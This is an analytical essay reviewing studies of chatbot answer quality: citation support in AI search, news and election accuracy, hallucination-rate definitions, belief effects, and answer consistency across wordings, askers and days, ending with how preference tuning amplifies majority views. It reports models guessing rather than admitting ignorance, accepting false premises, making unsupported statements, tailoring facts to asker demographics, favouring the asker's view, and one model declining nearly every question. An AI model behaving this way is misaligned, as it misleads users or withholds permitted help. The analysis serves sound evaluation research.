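DeepTRACE dates its results to August 2025, but its figures for You.com, Perplexity and Bing are probably a year older. Most of the same researchers had already tested these three services with the same 303 questions for *Search Engines in an AI Era* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2024), which describes the services as they stood in August 2024. Both papers report one-sided answers to 50–80% of debate questions. In both, Perplexity's answers averaged 18.8 statements, and over 90% of its answers were very confident. In both, Bing listed an average of 4.0 sources per answer, left more than a third of them uncited, and needed only about half of them.

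Live services that change often would be unlikely to reproduce so many figures a year later. The human checks also match, with correlations of 0.72 for confidence and 0.62 for whether a source supports a statement. Both papers report about 80,000 support judgments, although the later one covers three times as many answers. The one figure that differs is the share of statements that no listed source supported, which was roughly 25–30% in 2024 and 23–47% in 2025, so the researchers may have graded some old answers again. DeepTRACE does not mention reusing data, but the safest reading is that the results for these three services describe 2024 and only the other six describe 2025.

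The 2024 audit used GPT-4o as its judge, while DeepTRACE names GPT-5 as its default. If the human checks also date from 2024, they tested GPT-4o. GPT-5 may well be the better judge, but the published correlations would not show that.

The earlier paper, unlike DeepTRACE, records how people used the answers. In 90-minute sessions, 21 participants, most of them researchers or doctoral students, each used one of the three services and Google. The researchers asked for their opinions on ProCon topics, then wrote questions that leaned towards or against those opinions, such as why zoos should exist or why they should not. With Google, participants hovered over about 12 sources per question and clicked on about four. With the answer services, they hovered over two and clicked on about one.

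Participants checked the fewest sources when the question leaned toward their own opinion, clicking on an average of 0.48, compared with 1.72 when it went against their opinion. Readers are therefore least likely to check a one-sided answer when it confirms what they already think. The sample was small and unusually well educated, though well-educated people might be expected to check more than most.

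### Citations that don't support the answer

DeepTRACE also measured whether the sources supported the statements in the answers. It counted a relevant statement as unsupported if none of the sources listed with the answer backed it up. In deep-research modes, the share of relevant statements that were unsupported ranged from 12.5% for GPT-5 to 97.5% for Perplexity. It was 58.9% for GPT-5's ordinary web search. The share of citations that pointed to a source supporting the statement ranged from 31.4% for GPT-5's web search to 79.1% for its deep-research mode.

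An unsupported statement may be true rather than fabricated. The model could have learned it in training or read it on a page that it did not list. The auditors' software also couldn't open about 15% of the web pages, often because of paywalls, and they left these pages out of the calculation. A statement supported only by a paywalled article would therefore count as unsupported. DeepTRACE did not check whether answers were correct, so its figures measure how well a reader could verify the answers.

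Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. Perplexity's deep-research answers averaged 30.1 statements with 0.2 citations each, or about six citations per answer. If 58% of those citations were accurate, as DeepTRACE reports, the average answer had at least three or four statements with a source that supported them, unless several citations shared a statement. But if 22.5% of the statements were relevant, or about seven per answer, and 97.5% of those were unsupported, only about one answer in six contained a supported relevant statement. Both results could hold only if almost all the accurate citations belonged to statements that the judge considered irrelevant, but the judge was instructed to treat cited sentences as relevant in nearly every case.

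Copilot's figures conflict in the same way. Averages of percentages needn't multiply exactly, since answers differ in length, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The extreme rates for Perplexity and Copilot are therefore poor evidence about those products. The figures for GPT-5 and Gemini don't have this problem, and by those figures between an eighth and a half of relevant statements still lack support.

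### News and elections

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested whether chatbots get recent facts right. Each day from 9 to 22 February 2026, they collected stories from six BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Gemini 3 Flash turned the stories into 2,100 multiple-choice questions with five options each. The questions covered details such as the time and place of a car crash in Kanpur, or how many detainees had been moved from Syria to Iraq. Six chatbots answered with web search switched on, usually within a day of publication, and a program compared the chosen option with the right one.

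Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% of questions correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older, smaller GPT-4o mini 69.0%. Earlier systems scored roughly 70–80% on comparable tests. Gemini 3 Flash's lead over Grok 4 is too small to mean much, because it may have had an advantage on questions it wrote.

The multiple-choice format inflates these scores. Without search, the models still chose the right option 51–61% of the time for events that happened after their training ended. Random guessing would have scored 20%, so the options must have hinted strongly at the answers. Suzgun and colleagues later ran one day's questions with and without options, and had three language models grade the written answers. Without options, accuracy fell by 11–13% for the best systems and by 16–17% on average. BBC stories are also easy to find on the web, and some AI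 companies have more permission than others to collect them, so a local newspaper's stories would probably produce lower scores and a different ranking.

Results were worst in Hindi, at 79%, compared with 89–91% in the other languages. The models often relied on English-language pages that gave different details, though a reader would have no reason to suspect this from the fluent Hindi of the answers. For Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

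Models failed most seriously on questions containing a small factual mistake, the kind people make when they half remember a story, such as asking what a minister said in a speech that someone else gave. Models that had answered 88–96% of ordinary questions correctly got only 19–70% of these right. The most vulnerable model accepted the mistake 64% of the time and built its answer on it. Noticing the mistake and finding the right fact were partly separate skills. The model that spotted the most mistakes, 80% of them, came second for accuracy, while the most accurate model spotted only 59% but was better at finding the right source.

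A much harsher result came from Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems and so has an interest in finding faults. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about politics, healthcare, foreign affairs and other news topics. The answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time", and nearly 36% of them contained at least one factual error.

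The 90% figure counts every election answer that failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Since 36% failed on accuracy, at least 54% must have failed only on bias or choice of sources, without containing a factual error. Those two criteria are matters of judgment, and their failure rates depend on who graded the answers and how strictly. If answers failed each of them independently about 60% of the time, the combined failure rate would be about 90%, so a company could choose a cautious or an alarming headline from the same grades.

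The 36% figure is easier to interpret, and it is compatible with what Suzgun and colleagues found three months earlier. Their questions tested one fact each, but a written answer about an election may contain many, so a chatbot can get nearly every fact right and still make a mistake in more than a third of its answers. For example, if an answer makes nine factual claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%.

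### How to read a hallucination rate

Neither news audit measures how often a chatbot makes something up when it doesn't know. For current models the most useful figures come from Omniscience, a test of factual recall in areas such as law, health, business and software engineering. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs it and publishes a "hallucination rate" that readers often take for the share of all answers that are false. As Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it, the rate leaves out every question that the model answered correctly:

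$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partly right}+\text{not attempted}}$$

Artificial Analysis (2026) measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. In September 2026, it reported a rate of 72.6% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. For every 1,000 questions, the model gave 672 right answers, 238 wrong and 24 partly right, and did not attempt the other 66. The 238 wrong answers are 72.6% of the 328 questions it didn't get right, but 23.8% of all questions and 25.5% of those it attempted.

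A model's hallucination rate can rise even as it gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Suppose one model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 25 wrong, and declines 25. It answered half of the 50 questions it didn't get right, so its rate is 50%. Another gets 80 right and 15 wrong, and declines five. Its rate is 75%, because it guesses more often on the questions it can't answer. The measure is useful because it separates a model's willingness to guess from how much it knows. When Kalai and colleagues gave models the SimpleQA questions with no added instruction, o4-mini answered 76.8% wrongly and declined 2.6%, a hallucination rate of 97%. GPT-5-mini answered 20.8% wrongly and declined 63.2%, a rate of 25%.

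The current version of the test, introduced in October 2026, drops questions that had become too easy. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11% and Command A+ with 14%. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of the models listed, 68%. The test also gives a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Carbon's net score of 54 implies that it answered about 59% of questions correctly and just under 5% wrongly. Fable 5.1's net score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% wrongly, a hallucination rate of about 69%.

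For every 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gives about nine more right answers than Carbon and 17 more wrong ones. Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about 0.54 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Someone trying to remember the name of a film could reasonably prefer Fable 5.1, but someone checking the dose of a medicine should prefer Carbon.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest flagship models may behave differently again. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second for accuracy on the test, but accuracy doesn't show how often a model guesses. That rate varied widely among their predecessors. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), it fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting, with no loss of accuracy. Anthropic's rate rose from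 63.6% for Claude Fable 5 to 72.6% for Fable 5.1.

Models have still clearly improved over the past year. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero, giving about as many wrong answers as right ones. Carbon's 54 comes from a harder set of questions.

Besides fabrications, the wrong answers on the test will include mix-ups between related things, which made up a large share of the confident errors that Huang and colleagues examined, and may include errors copied from the training text. The questions are also deliberately difficult, so a person who asks a chatbot about everyday matters will see fewer errors than these figures suggest, particularly if the chatbot can look things up.

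### What people believe afterwards

Faulty answers matter mainly because people may believe them. In *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) measured whether people do. Most of the team worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and one worked at Anthropic, which made one of the models tested.

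The researchers first surveyed 2,499 UK adults just after the July 2024 general election. Of those who used chatbots, 32% had asked one about current affairs or politics in the previous four weeks, which the researchers equate to 13% of eligible voters. Most of these users thought the answers were accurate.

The researchers then ran a trial with 1,147 other people. Each participant rated how far they agreed with 16 statements, half true and half false, about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. The researchers randomly assigned participants two of the four topics to research, and either a chatbot or an ordinary internet search to use. The chatbots were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and a Mistral model. Afterwards, everyone rated the statements again.

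People who used a chatbot and people who used a search engine both became better informed. On a seven-point scale, chatbot users' agreement with true statements rose by 0.13 and their agreement with false ones fell by 0.18. For search engine users, the rise was 0.08 and the fall was 0.10. Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, compared with about 20 for search engine users. Both groups' political opinions moved in a progressive direction by similar amounts.

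This is good evidence that chatbots don't leave their users much worse informed than a web search would, but weaker evidence that the two are equally good. In the statistical model, research improved people's ability to tell true statements from false ones by 0.26, and using a chatbot added a further 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. Luettgau and colleagues had decided in advance to treat any effect between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible. They regard the result as support for equivalence because their interval encloses that range, but the usual rule requires the interval to fit inside the range. The data are compatible with no difference, but also with a chatbot being worse by about a third of the whole benefit of doing research, or better by half of it.

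In separate experiments with 1,711 people, the researchers instructed GPT-4o either to support whatever the user already believed or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction made a detectable difference to which statements people believed. This may be because people who have a specific statement in mind look for the fact they need and pay little attention to the rest of the answer.

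The trial and the audits can be reconciled, partly because they judge chatbots against different standards. The trial compares them with web searches, which also turn up errors and slanted pages, while the audits compare them with a perfect answer. An answer can contain an invented detail and still correct a false belief about immigration. The four topics were also widely discussed, so the relevant facts would have appeared many times in the models' training data. Training data is less likely to cover an obscure court case or yesterday's casualty figures.

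Belief in particular statements is also a poor measure of one-sidedness, because someone may learn several true facts from a chatbot and never hear the best argument on the other side. The tested chatbots could not search the web, as most now can. A new trial would have trouble finding a comparison group that didn't use AI, because many search engines now put an AI-written summary above their results.

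### Causes and newer models

An audit of a finished product can show that an answer is faulty without showing why. The answer may depend on the base model, the fine-tuning, the operator's hidden instructions, the search software and the pages it found. It may also come from a different model than the one named. When Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's software passed requests it had flagged for safety reasons to an older model, which wrote some of the answers.

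Suzgun and colleagues classified the chatbots' errors and found that more than 70% arose because the chatbot retrieved the wrong page or no relevant page. When it retrieved the right page, it almost always answered correctly. Better search would therefore fix most of the mistakes about recent news. But a failed search doesn't explain why a chatbot gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it hadn't found the right one. The main test couldn't be used to investigate this, because a chatbot had to choose one of five options or be marked wrong. Kalai and colleagues say this kind of grading encourages guessing.

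DeepTRACE tested GPT-5 in two modes and found that the share of one-sided answers fell from 69.7% with ordinary web search to 54.7% with deep research. The drop can't be attributed to better research, because the deep research reports were also four times as long and drew on more sources, and longer answers are more likely to include a statement from each side. The comparison also doesn't show what fine-tuning contributed. Measuring that would require putting the same debate questions to a base model and to the fine-tuned versions made from it, which none of these audits did.

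These findings may not hold for newer models. The companies have replaced most of the models in the news audit and in DeepTRACE, and the Omniscience results show that the tendency to guess can nearly halve or rise by nine points from one model to the next. One-sidedness could change as quickly. Because Venkit and colleagues released their questions, other researchers can put them to current chatbots. The results would be far more informative if those researchers added a neutral version of each question and counted answers with no arguments separately from answers with arguments on only one side.

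## Whether answers stay the same across wordings, askers and days

Auditors usually ask a chatbot each question in one wording. Someone who words the question differently, or asks it a week later, may get a different answer, and the audit's grade would not apply to it. Consistency is how much a chatbot's answers agree when people ask it for the same thing.

Researchers measure consistency by changing one feature of the request and comparing the answers. To test paraphrase consistency, they change only the wording, as in "When did the line open?" and "What was the railway's opening year?" They can also ask related questions and check that the answers fit together. For example, a chatbot that dates the opening to 1887 should agree that the line existed in 1890. Other tests translate the question, add details about the person asking, or repeat the same words on another day. These tests are easy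 to run because researchers don't need to know the correct answer, but a chatbot that consistently gives the same wrong year can still get a perfect score.

### Steady scores and changing answers

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the questions from four benchmarks, both in the original wording and in several paraphrases. SimpleQA and TruthfulQA test factual accuracy, and TruthfulQA's questions invite common misconceptions. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and MATH-500 contains harder ones. The newest models were GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family, both from 2025. The researchers turned off random sampling so that differences between answers would come from the wording.

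Much of the work went into checking the paraphrases, because one that changes the question would make a consistent model look inconsistent. GPT-4.1 mini wrote them, following a hint such as "reorder the clauses" or "use a casual tone". A program discarded any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. GPT-4.1 mini then judged whether the two versions asked for the same information, and a smaller model checked that each version implied the other. Finally, five people compared about 1,250 pairs of questions and agreed with the software on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the benchmark.

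Paraphrasing the questions usually changed average accuracy by no more than five percentage points, and the largest change was 7.3 points. Answers to individual questions were much less stable. For up to 23% of questions, the answer to the original wording got a different grade from the most common grade among the paraphrases. In up to 47.5% of paraphrase sets, the answers did not all get the same grade. These maximums come from very small models. For GPT-4.1, the share of questions with a changed grade ranged from 3% on GSM8K to 14% on SimpleQA.

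The SimpleQA results for GPT-4.1 show how a score can stay the same while the answers behind it change. Per 1,000 questions, they work out as follows:

| | Usually right on paraphrases | Usually not right on paraphrases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on original wording | 340 | 43 | 383 |
| Not right on original wording | 44 | 573 | 617 |
| Total | 384 | 616 | 1,000 |

The model lost 43 right answers and gained 44, so its score changed by only 0.1 percentage points. These changes affected nearly 9% of the questions. On another 5%, the model switched between giving a wrong answer and declining to answer.

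Rewording can also make a model decline to answer more often. GPT-4o declined 56% of the original SimpleQA questions and 64% of the paraphrases. It gave fewer right answers and fewer wrong answers to the paraphrases.

The study probably undercounts changes in wrong answers, because two different wrong answers get the same grade and count as consistent. For example, a chatbot might wrongly date the railway to 1887 in reply to one wording and to 1891 in reply to another. For the mathematics problems, Faghih and colleagues also compared the numbers the models gave. For two random wordings of a GSM8K problem, the smallest Qwen 3 model got different grades 23% of the time but gave different numbers 42% of the time. They did not compare answers this way for the factual questions, where wrong answers that vary between wordings would be a useful sign of fabrication.

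GSM8K also has an error in the other direction. People disagreed with the software on 7.6% of the pairs they checked, and each problem had about eight paraphrases. If every disagreement meant that the paraphrase had changed the problem, and these errors were spread randomly, about half of the problems would have at least one faulty paraphrase. All 13 models lost 3 to 6.5 points of average accuracy on this benchmark, as one would expect if a few per cent of the paraphrases no longer had the original answer.

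When Faghih and colleagues also required GPT-5 to approve each GSM8K paraphrase, agreement with people rose to about 98%. The share of questions with a changed grade fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1 mini, but only from 13.7% to 13.1% for Llama 3 8B. The researchers conclude that their findings hold under the stricter check. That is right for the weaker models, but for the strongest ones the check removed a third to a half of the apparent inconsistency on this benchmark. This doubt applies less to the factual benchmarks, because people accepted 97% or 98% of the pairs.

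Larger models were generally more consistent. Letting a model write out its reasoning before answering also helped on average. With reasoning, the share of changed grades for the largest Qwen 3 model fell from 14% to 10% on TruthfulQA but rose from 15% to 21% on SimpleQA. Reasoning may help a model reject a common misconception without helping it produce a name it never learned.

### Right at least once and right every time

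GPT-4.1 answered 76.3% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly in their original wording. It answered 85.7% correctly in at least one wording, but only 58.5% correctly in every wording. On SimpleQA, the corresponding figures were 38.3%, 49.2% and 25.0%.

Faghih and colleagues treat "right at least once" as an estimate of what the model knows and "right every time" as an estimate of what it knows reliably. They argue that a model is very unlikely to guess right by chance when it can write anything. Someone who knows only that the capital of France is a city still has thousands of cities to choose from. This argument is good for questions with many plausible answers, but weaker when the model has narrowed the answer to three likely years, and weaker still when the answer is yes or no.

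The gap also depends on how many times the researchers ask. Suppose a model has a probability *q* of being right on each of *n* wordings, independently of the others. Then

$$P(\text{right at least once})=1-(1-q)^n,\qquad P(\text{right every time})=q^n$$

If a model's answers to nine wordings of a question were independent, a model that is right 10% of the time on each wording would be right at least once on 61% of questions, which would look like a lot of hidden knowledge. A model that is right 90% of the time on each would be right every time on only 39%. Real answers to paraphrases are far from independent, so the actual effects are smaller, but adding paraphrases can only raise the share of questions answered correctly at least once and lower the share answered correctly every time. Results from studies that used different numbers of paraphrases therefore can't be compared directly.

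Average accuracy across wordings is the most useful measure for a person who asks once, in their own words, because it is their chance of getting a right answer. How often a chatbot gets a question right every time matters more to an organisation such as a benefits office, which must give all its callers the same correct rule. How often it gets a question right at least once is useful only if there is some way to pick out the right answer.

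Faghih and colleagues tried to draw out the hidden knowledge by having models paraphrase each question before answering it. Six of the seven models they tested gave more right answers to SimpleQA questions, and the researchers present this as a partial remedy. But the method seems to have led some models to guess more. GPT-3.5's right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. For Qwen 3 8B, right answers rose by 1.3 points and wrong ones by 28. Only GPT-4.1 clearly improved, with right answers up 2.4 points and wrong ones up 0.2.

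### Consistency on disputed topics

Researchers can't check a model's answers to value-laden questions against a right answer, but they can test whether the model takes the same side each time. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, had GPT-4 write such questions about life in the United States, China, Germany and Japan. Counting translations, the set had about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, including controversial ones such as euthanasia and uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving.

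The researchers compared a model's answers across paraphrases, across related questions on one topic, across four languages, and between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of a question. For multiple-choice questions they used the probabilities that the model gave to the options. Their measure builds on the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two sets of probabilities, *P* and *Q*:

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

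Here D_KL is the same divergence that preference tuning uses as a penalty for drifting. For a group of answers, the researchers found the set of probabilities closest to all of them and averaged the distances from it. A score of 0 means that the model gave the same probabilities every time. The maximum for a question with two options is about 0.46, which a model reaches by switching from certain support to certain opposition. (That maximum matches the square root of the formula's value, so the published scores appear to be square roots.)

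Large models (at least 34 billion parameters) were fairly consistent on all four comparisons. On related questions about American topics, the tuned Llama 3 had an average inconsistency of 0.19, compared with 0.29 for human participants. Models were less consistent on controversial topics than on others. The tuned Llama 3's inconsistency was about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights, and overall it was more than twice as consistent on uncontroversial topics as on controversial ones. For GPT-4o, the difference between the two kinds of topic was only about 17%.

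Base models were more consistent than their tuned versions, except when Llama 3 answered paraphrased questions. The base models were also about equally consistent on every topic. On related questions, the Llama 3 base model's scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.20 across topics, while the tuned version's ranged from 0 to 0.45. Moore and colleagues could not investigate the cause because the developers had not published their fine-tuning data.

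Part of the difference may come from how inconsistency is measured. A model that moves from 55% support to 45% has changed sides but scores only about 0.04, while one that moves from 99% to 1% scores 0.44. If tuning makes a model more certain of whichever answer it prefers, its inconsistency score will rise even if it changes sides no more often than before. The comparison with people has the same problem, because the human participants each chose one option, which the researchers counted as 100% support, so every change of mind counted in full. Counting how often the preferred answer changed would show whether tuned models change sides more than base models do, and whether people change sides more than either.

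Huang and colleagues' later comparison of base and tuned models doesn't settle the matter, because they repeated factual questions in one wording and did not reword questions about values. But the two sets of results are compatible, because a model that gives one answer nearly all the probability will tend to repeat it when the wording stays the same, and its answers will change sharply if a new wording favours a different one.

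Moore and colleagues call models "relatively consistent", while Faghih and colleagues found widespread conflict between answers. Both can be right, because the studies tested different models. The highest rates of conflict in the 2026 study came from models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, while the 2024 finding of consistency applies to much larger ones. The studies also count differently. If a model gives the same answer to eight wordings and a different answer to the ninth, the whole set counts as conflicting, but the average distance between the answers is small. The questions differ too. A yes-or-no question about euthanasia has two possible answers, and the subject is common in training data, whereas a SimpleQA question may have hundreds of plausible answers and a correct one that rarely appears in that data.

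### Different askers and different days

A chatbot may know details about a user from earlier messages or a stored profile. In *ConsistencyAI*, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether such details affect the facts it gives. They asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, including abortion access, gun control and the trade deficit. They repeated each request 100 times, each time describing a different fictional American. The descriptions came from a public dataset that reflects US census statistics, and included age, sex, education and occupation.

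Software converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the responses were on a scale with a maximum of 1. Grok 4 had the highest average, 0.91, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest, 0.67. Answers about the trade deficit were the most alike, at 0.92, and answers about housing costs were the least alike, at 0.82.

These scores don't show how much the asker matters, since responses also vary when the same person repeats a question. Banyas and colleagues therefore ran a control in which each model answered the same fictional person 100 times. For 20 of the 25 models, responses varied more when the person changed than when the same person asked again. When the researchers compared only the names in the responses, such as those of agencies and scientific bodies, this was true of only 14 models, close to the number expected by chance. The control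 also used only one person and one topic, genetically modified food. The results are reasonable evidence that the asker affects what a response emphasises, but only weak evidence of an effect on which facts it contains.

Banyas and colleagues write that answers on sensitive or contested topics were less stable, but they also report no robust link between consistency and controversy. Their scores fit the second statement better. Housing costs had the lowest consistency, though they are not the most divisive subject on the list. Abortion access had the third-lowest, but crime by illegal immigrants had the second-highest.

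When the researchers asked Qwen3-Max whether the US–Mexico border was secure, for example, it opened either with facts about border enforcement or with facts about geography, such as the border's length. The fictional people who got the enforcement opening were 39 years old on average and 51% were women, while those who got the geography opening were 21 on average and 64% were women. The researchers suggest that the model associates age and sex with political views on the border, though the figures show only that the opening varied with age and sex. Even so, two readers could begin with quite different ideas of what the question was about.

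*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, examined how chatbots' answers changed from day to day. The charity asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, which would give about 1,500 answers per chatbot if it missed no days. The questions ranged from simple facts to civic topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers, and its staff graded the answers by hand. The chatbots were reliable on many questions, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions.

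Full Fact describes clear failures of consistency in only "a handful of cases", including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer. Several of the other faults it found might well have recurred if a user had asked again the next day. For example, some chatbots presented outdated information as current, and some gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere.

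Asking once a day also makes it hard to explain why an answer changed. The company may have updated the model or its hidden instructions overnight, the chatbot's search may have found different pages, or the model may have picked different words by chance. If auditors asked each question several times a day, they could at least separate chance from the other causes, since only chance should produce much variation within a few minutes.

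### When the answer ought to change

Answers should sometimes vary across wordings, because rewording can change the question. Moore and colleagues read the 657 English paraphrases of their controversial questions and removed three for this reason. One original question was whether the government should give undocumented immigrants a path to citizenship, and its paraphrase was whether doing so was the government's responsibility. Someone who thinks this is wise policy but not a duty could answer yes to the first and no to the second.

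Related questions leave even more room for this. A person can think euthanasia morally acceptable in rare cases and still oppose legalising it, because they fear a law would put pressure on the old and ill. A model that answered the same way would look inconsistent. The high inconsistency score on this topic is therefore weak evidence of confusion, especially as people's answers varied widely too.

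Small differences in wording matter in factual questions as well. "When did the line open?" and "When did the first train run on it?" can have different answers, because builders often run trains on a line before it opens to the public. A chatbot that gives 1887 for the first and 1886 for the second may be more accurate than one that gives 1887 for both. A slanted question, such as "Why should we ban bottled water?", also differs in meaning from a neutral one, so a different answer to it is not in itself inconsistent.

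Askers' needs can also differ. In Banyas and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave minors simpler answers about the border, with analogies such as showing a library card. This lowered the similarity score, though many parents and teachers would approve of the simpler answers. If a description says where someone lives, regional figures on housing costs may be more useful than national ones. A reasonable test is whether each answer would still be true if the chatbot gave it to the other person. A 15-year-old and her father can get different explanations of how a border works, but they should get the same figure for its length.

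The language of a question can hint at what the person needs. Someone who asks in German about the rules for renting a flat probably wants the rules in Germany, Austria or Switzerland, and a chatbot that gave American rules to stay consistent across languages would be unhelpful. It could avoid most of this problem by naming the country whose rules it is describing.

An answer should also change when the facts do. A good reply about Lucy Letby's convictions in September 2026 would have mentioned the police inquiry that opened in August, which a June reply could not have included. Full Fact sensibly grades timeliness separately from consistency. A chatbot that gave the same answer for ten weeks would be consistent, but its answer would become wrong if a benefit rate changed during that time.

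When a question is contested, its wording may reasonably affect which position an answer discusses first or in most detail. But every answer should include the same seriously supported positions and give the same account of how strong the evidence is for each. A study that records only whether an answer supports or opposes something can't check this. It also can't distinguish a model that always sets out both sides from one that always avoids the question, since neither takes a side.

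### What a repeated answer proves

Disagreement between a chatbot's answers is stronger evidence of error than agreement is of accuracy. If a chatbot says that a railway opened in 1887 and later says 1889, at least one answer is wrong, and a reader can tell without looking up the date. If it says 1887 both times, that shows only that the model tends to produce 1887. The tendency might come from a reliable history of the line, from a web page that copied an error, or simply from 1887 being a plausible date for a Victorian railway. When Huang and colleagues sampled new answers from the tuned Mistral 7B, more than two-thirds of its confident errors recurred.

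A model can answer a question correctly every time without knowing the answer. With random sampling turned off, a model that guesses a stranger's birthday will usually repeat its guess, even in the rare case where the guess is right. Rewording the question may produce a different guess, which makes repeated lucky answers less likely but still possible.

Refusals complicate the inference further, because a model that declines everything is perfectly consistent. In Faghih and colleagues' SimpleQA results, the most consistent of these four models is also much the least informative:

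| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Changed grade when reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.4% | 2.5% | 97.1% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.7% | 79.9% | 4.4% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3% | 50.0% | 11.7% | 13.9% |
| GPT-4o | 19.8% | 24.4% | 55.8% | 19.1% |

Qwen looks stable because it hardly ever answers, and GPT-4.1 mini looks stable because it is usually wrong. GPT-4.1's grade changes twice as often as GPT-4.1 mini's, but GPT-4.1 gives more than twice as many right answers. GPT-4o's grade changes most often, partly because the model is near the threshold between attempting a question and declining it. Ranking these models by consistency alone would be misleading, so a consistency score should be reported with the shares of right, wrong and declined answers.

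Across many answers, consistency is still a useful sign of accuracy. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, test a model by placing a harmless sentence on the same subject before the question. For example, before asking which record the singer Rosalía released in 2019, they remark that artists can release records in any year of their careers. They draw 30 answers with such remarks and 30 without, and measure how far the two sets differ. If the remarks change the answers, the model probably didn't know the fact well.

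The researchers tested whether this measure could tell right answers from wrong ones, and averaged the results over 16 models. On SimpleQA it reached an AUROC of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. Agreement among repeated answers reached 0.79 and agreement across paraphrases 0.77, while asking the model how confident it was gave 0.49. On multiple-choice questions about statistics, none of the methods exceeded 0.60. Paraphrasing did slightly worse than plain repetition on all six benchmarks, which Wu and colleagues attribute partly to language models changing the meaning as they rephrase.

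The 0.79 for repeated answers is hard to reconcile with the 0.51 that Huang and colleagues found for tuned models. The teams used different models, questions and numbers of samples, and it isn't clear which of these explains the gap. Until that is known, developers who want to use agreement as a warning sign would be wise to test it on their own model and type of question.

Even with an AUROC of 0.82, many consistent answers are wrong, because most of the models' answers to SimpleQA were wrong. The same study takes this into account with another measure, which estimates the share of answers above a consistency threshold that are right, averaged over thresholds. For the cross-examination method on SimpleQA, it was 39%.

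Wu and colleagues call a question "biased" when models often get it wrong but rarely change their answer. They suggest that such questions trigger misconceptions that many models share. The statistics benchmark had a sizeable cluster of biased questions. Asking a second chatbot would help little with these, since it may well have learned the same misconception.

How much a repeated answer is worth therefore depends on how often the model is right about that kind of question. Suppose a model gives the same answer every time to 90% of the questions it gets right and to 50% of those it gets wrong. On a subject where it is right 90% of the time, a repeated answer has a 94% chance of being right:

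$$\frac{0.9\times0.9}{0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.5}=0.94$$

On a subject where it is right only 20% of the time, the same calculation gives 31%. Someone who asks three times for the capital of Canada and gets "Ottawa" each time can be nearly certain of the answer, though there was little need to ask more than once. Getting "1887" three times for an obscure railway is much weaker evidence, and the person asking still needs to look it up.

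## How preference tuning favours one view

A chatbot may always give the same side of a contested question because it learned that side from its training text, but preference tuning can also cause this. Tuning can make a chatbot almost always give the answer that a majority of raters prefer, reward answers that agree with the person asking, or pass on a political lean from the raters or the reward model. The majority effect can be calculated exactly, and researchers have measured the other two in several models. They can still only infer how much each effect contributes to the one-sided answers of deployed chatbots.

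### From a majority to near-certainty

Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A's score is then higher than B's by ln(7/3), or about 0.85. Ideal preference tuning divides this gap by β, the penalty weight for drifting from the starting model, and changes the odds accordingly:

$$\frac{\pi^{*}(A)}{\pi^{*}(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{7}{3}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

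If β is 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds of A by (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,784. A starting model that gave the two answers equally often would end up giving A 99.98% of the time and B 0.02%. If β is 1, the tuned model keeps the raters' split of 70 to 30. The same calculation for other majorities, again from an even start, gives these shares of answer A:

| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
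|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
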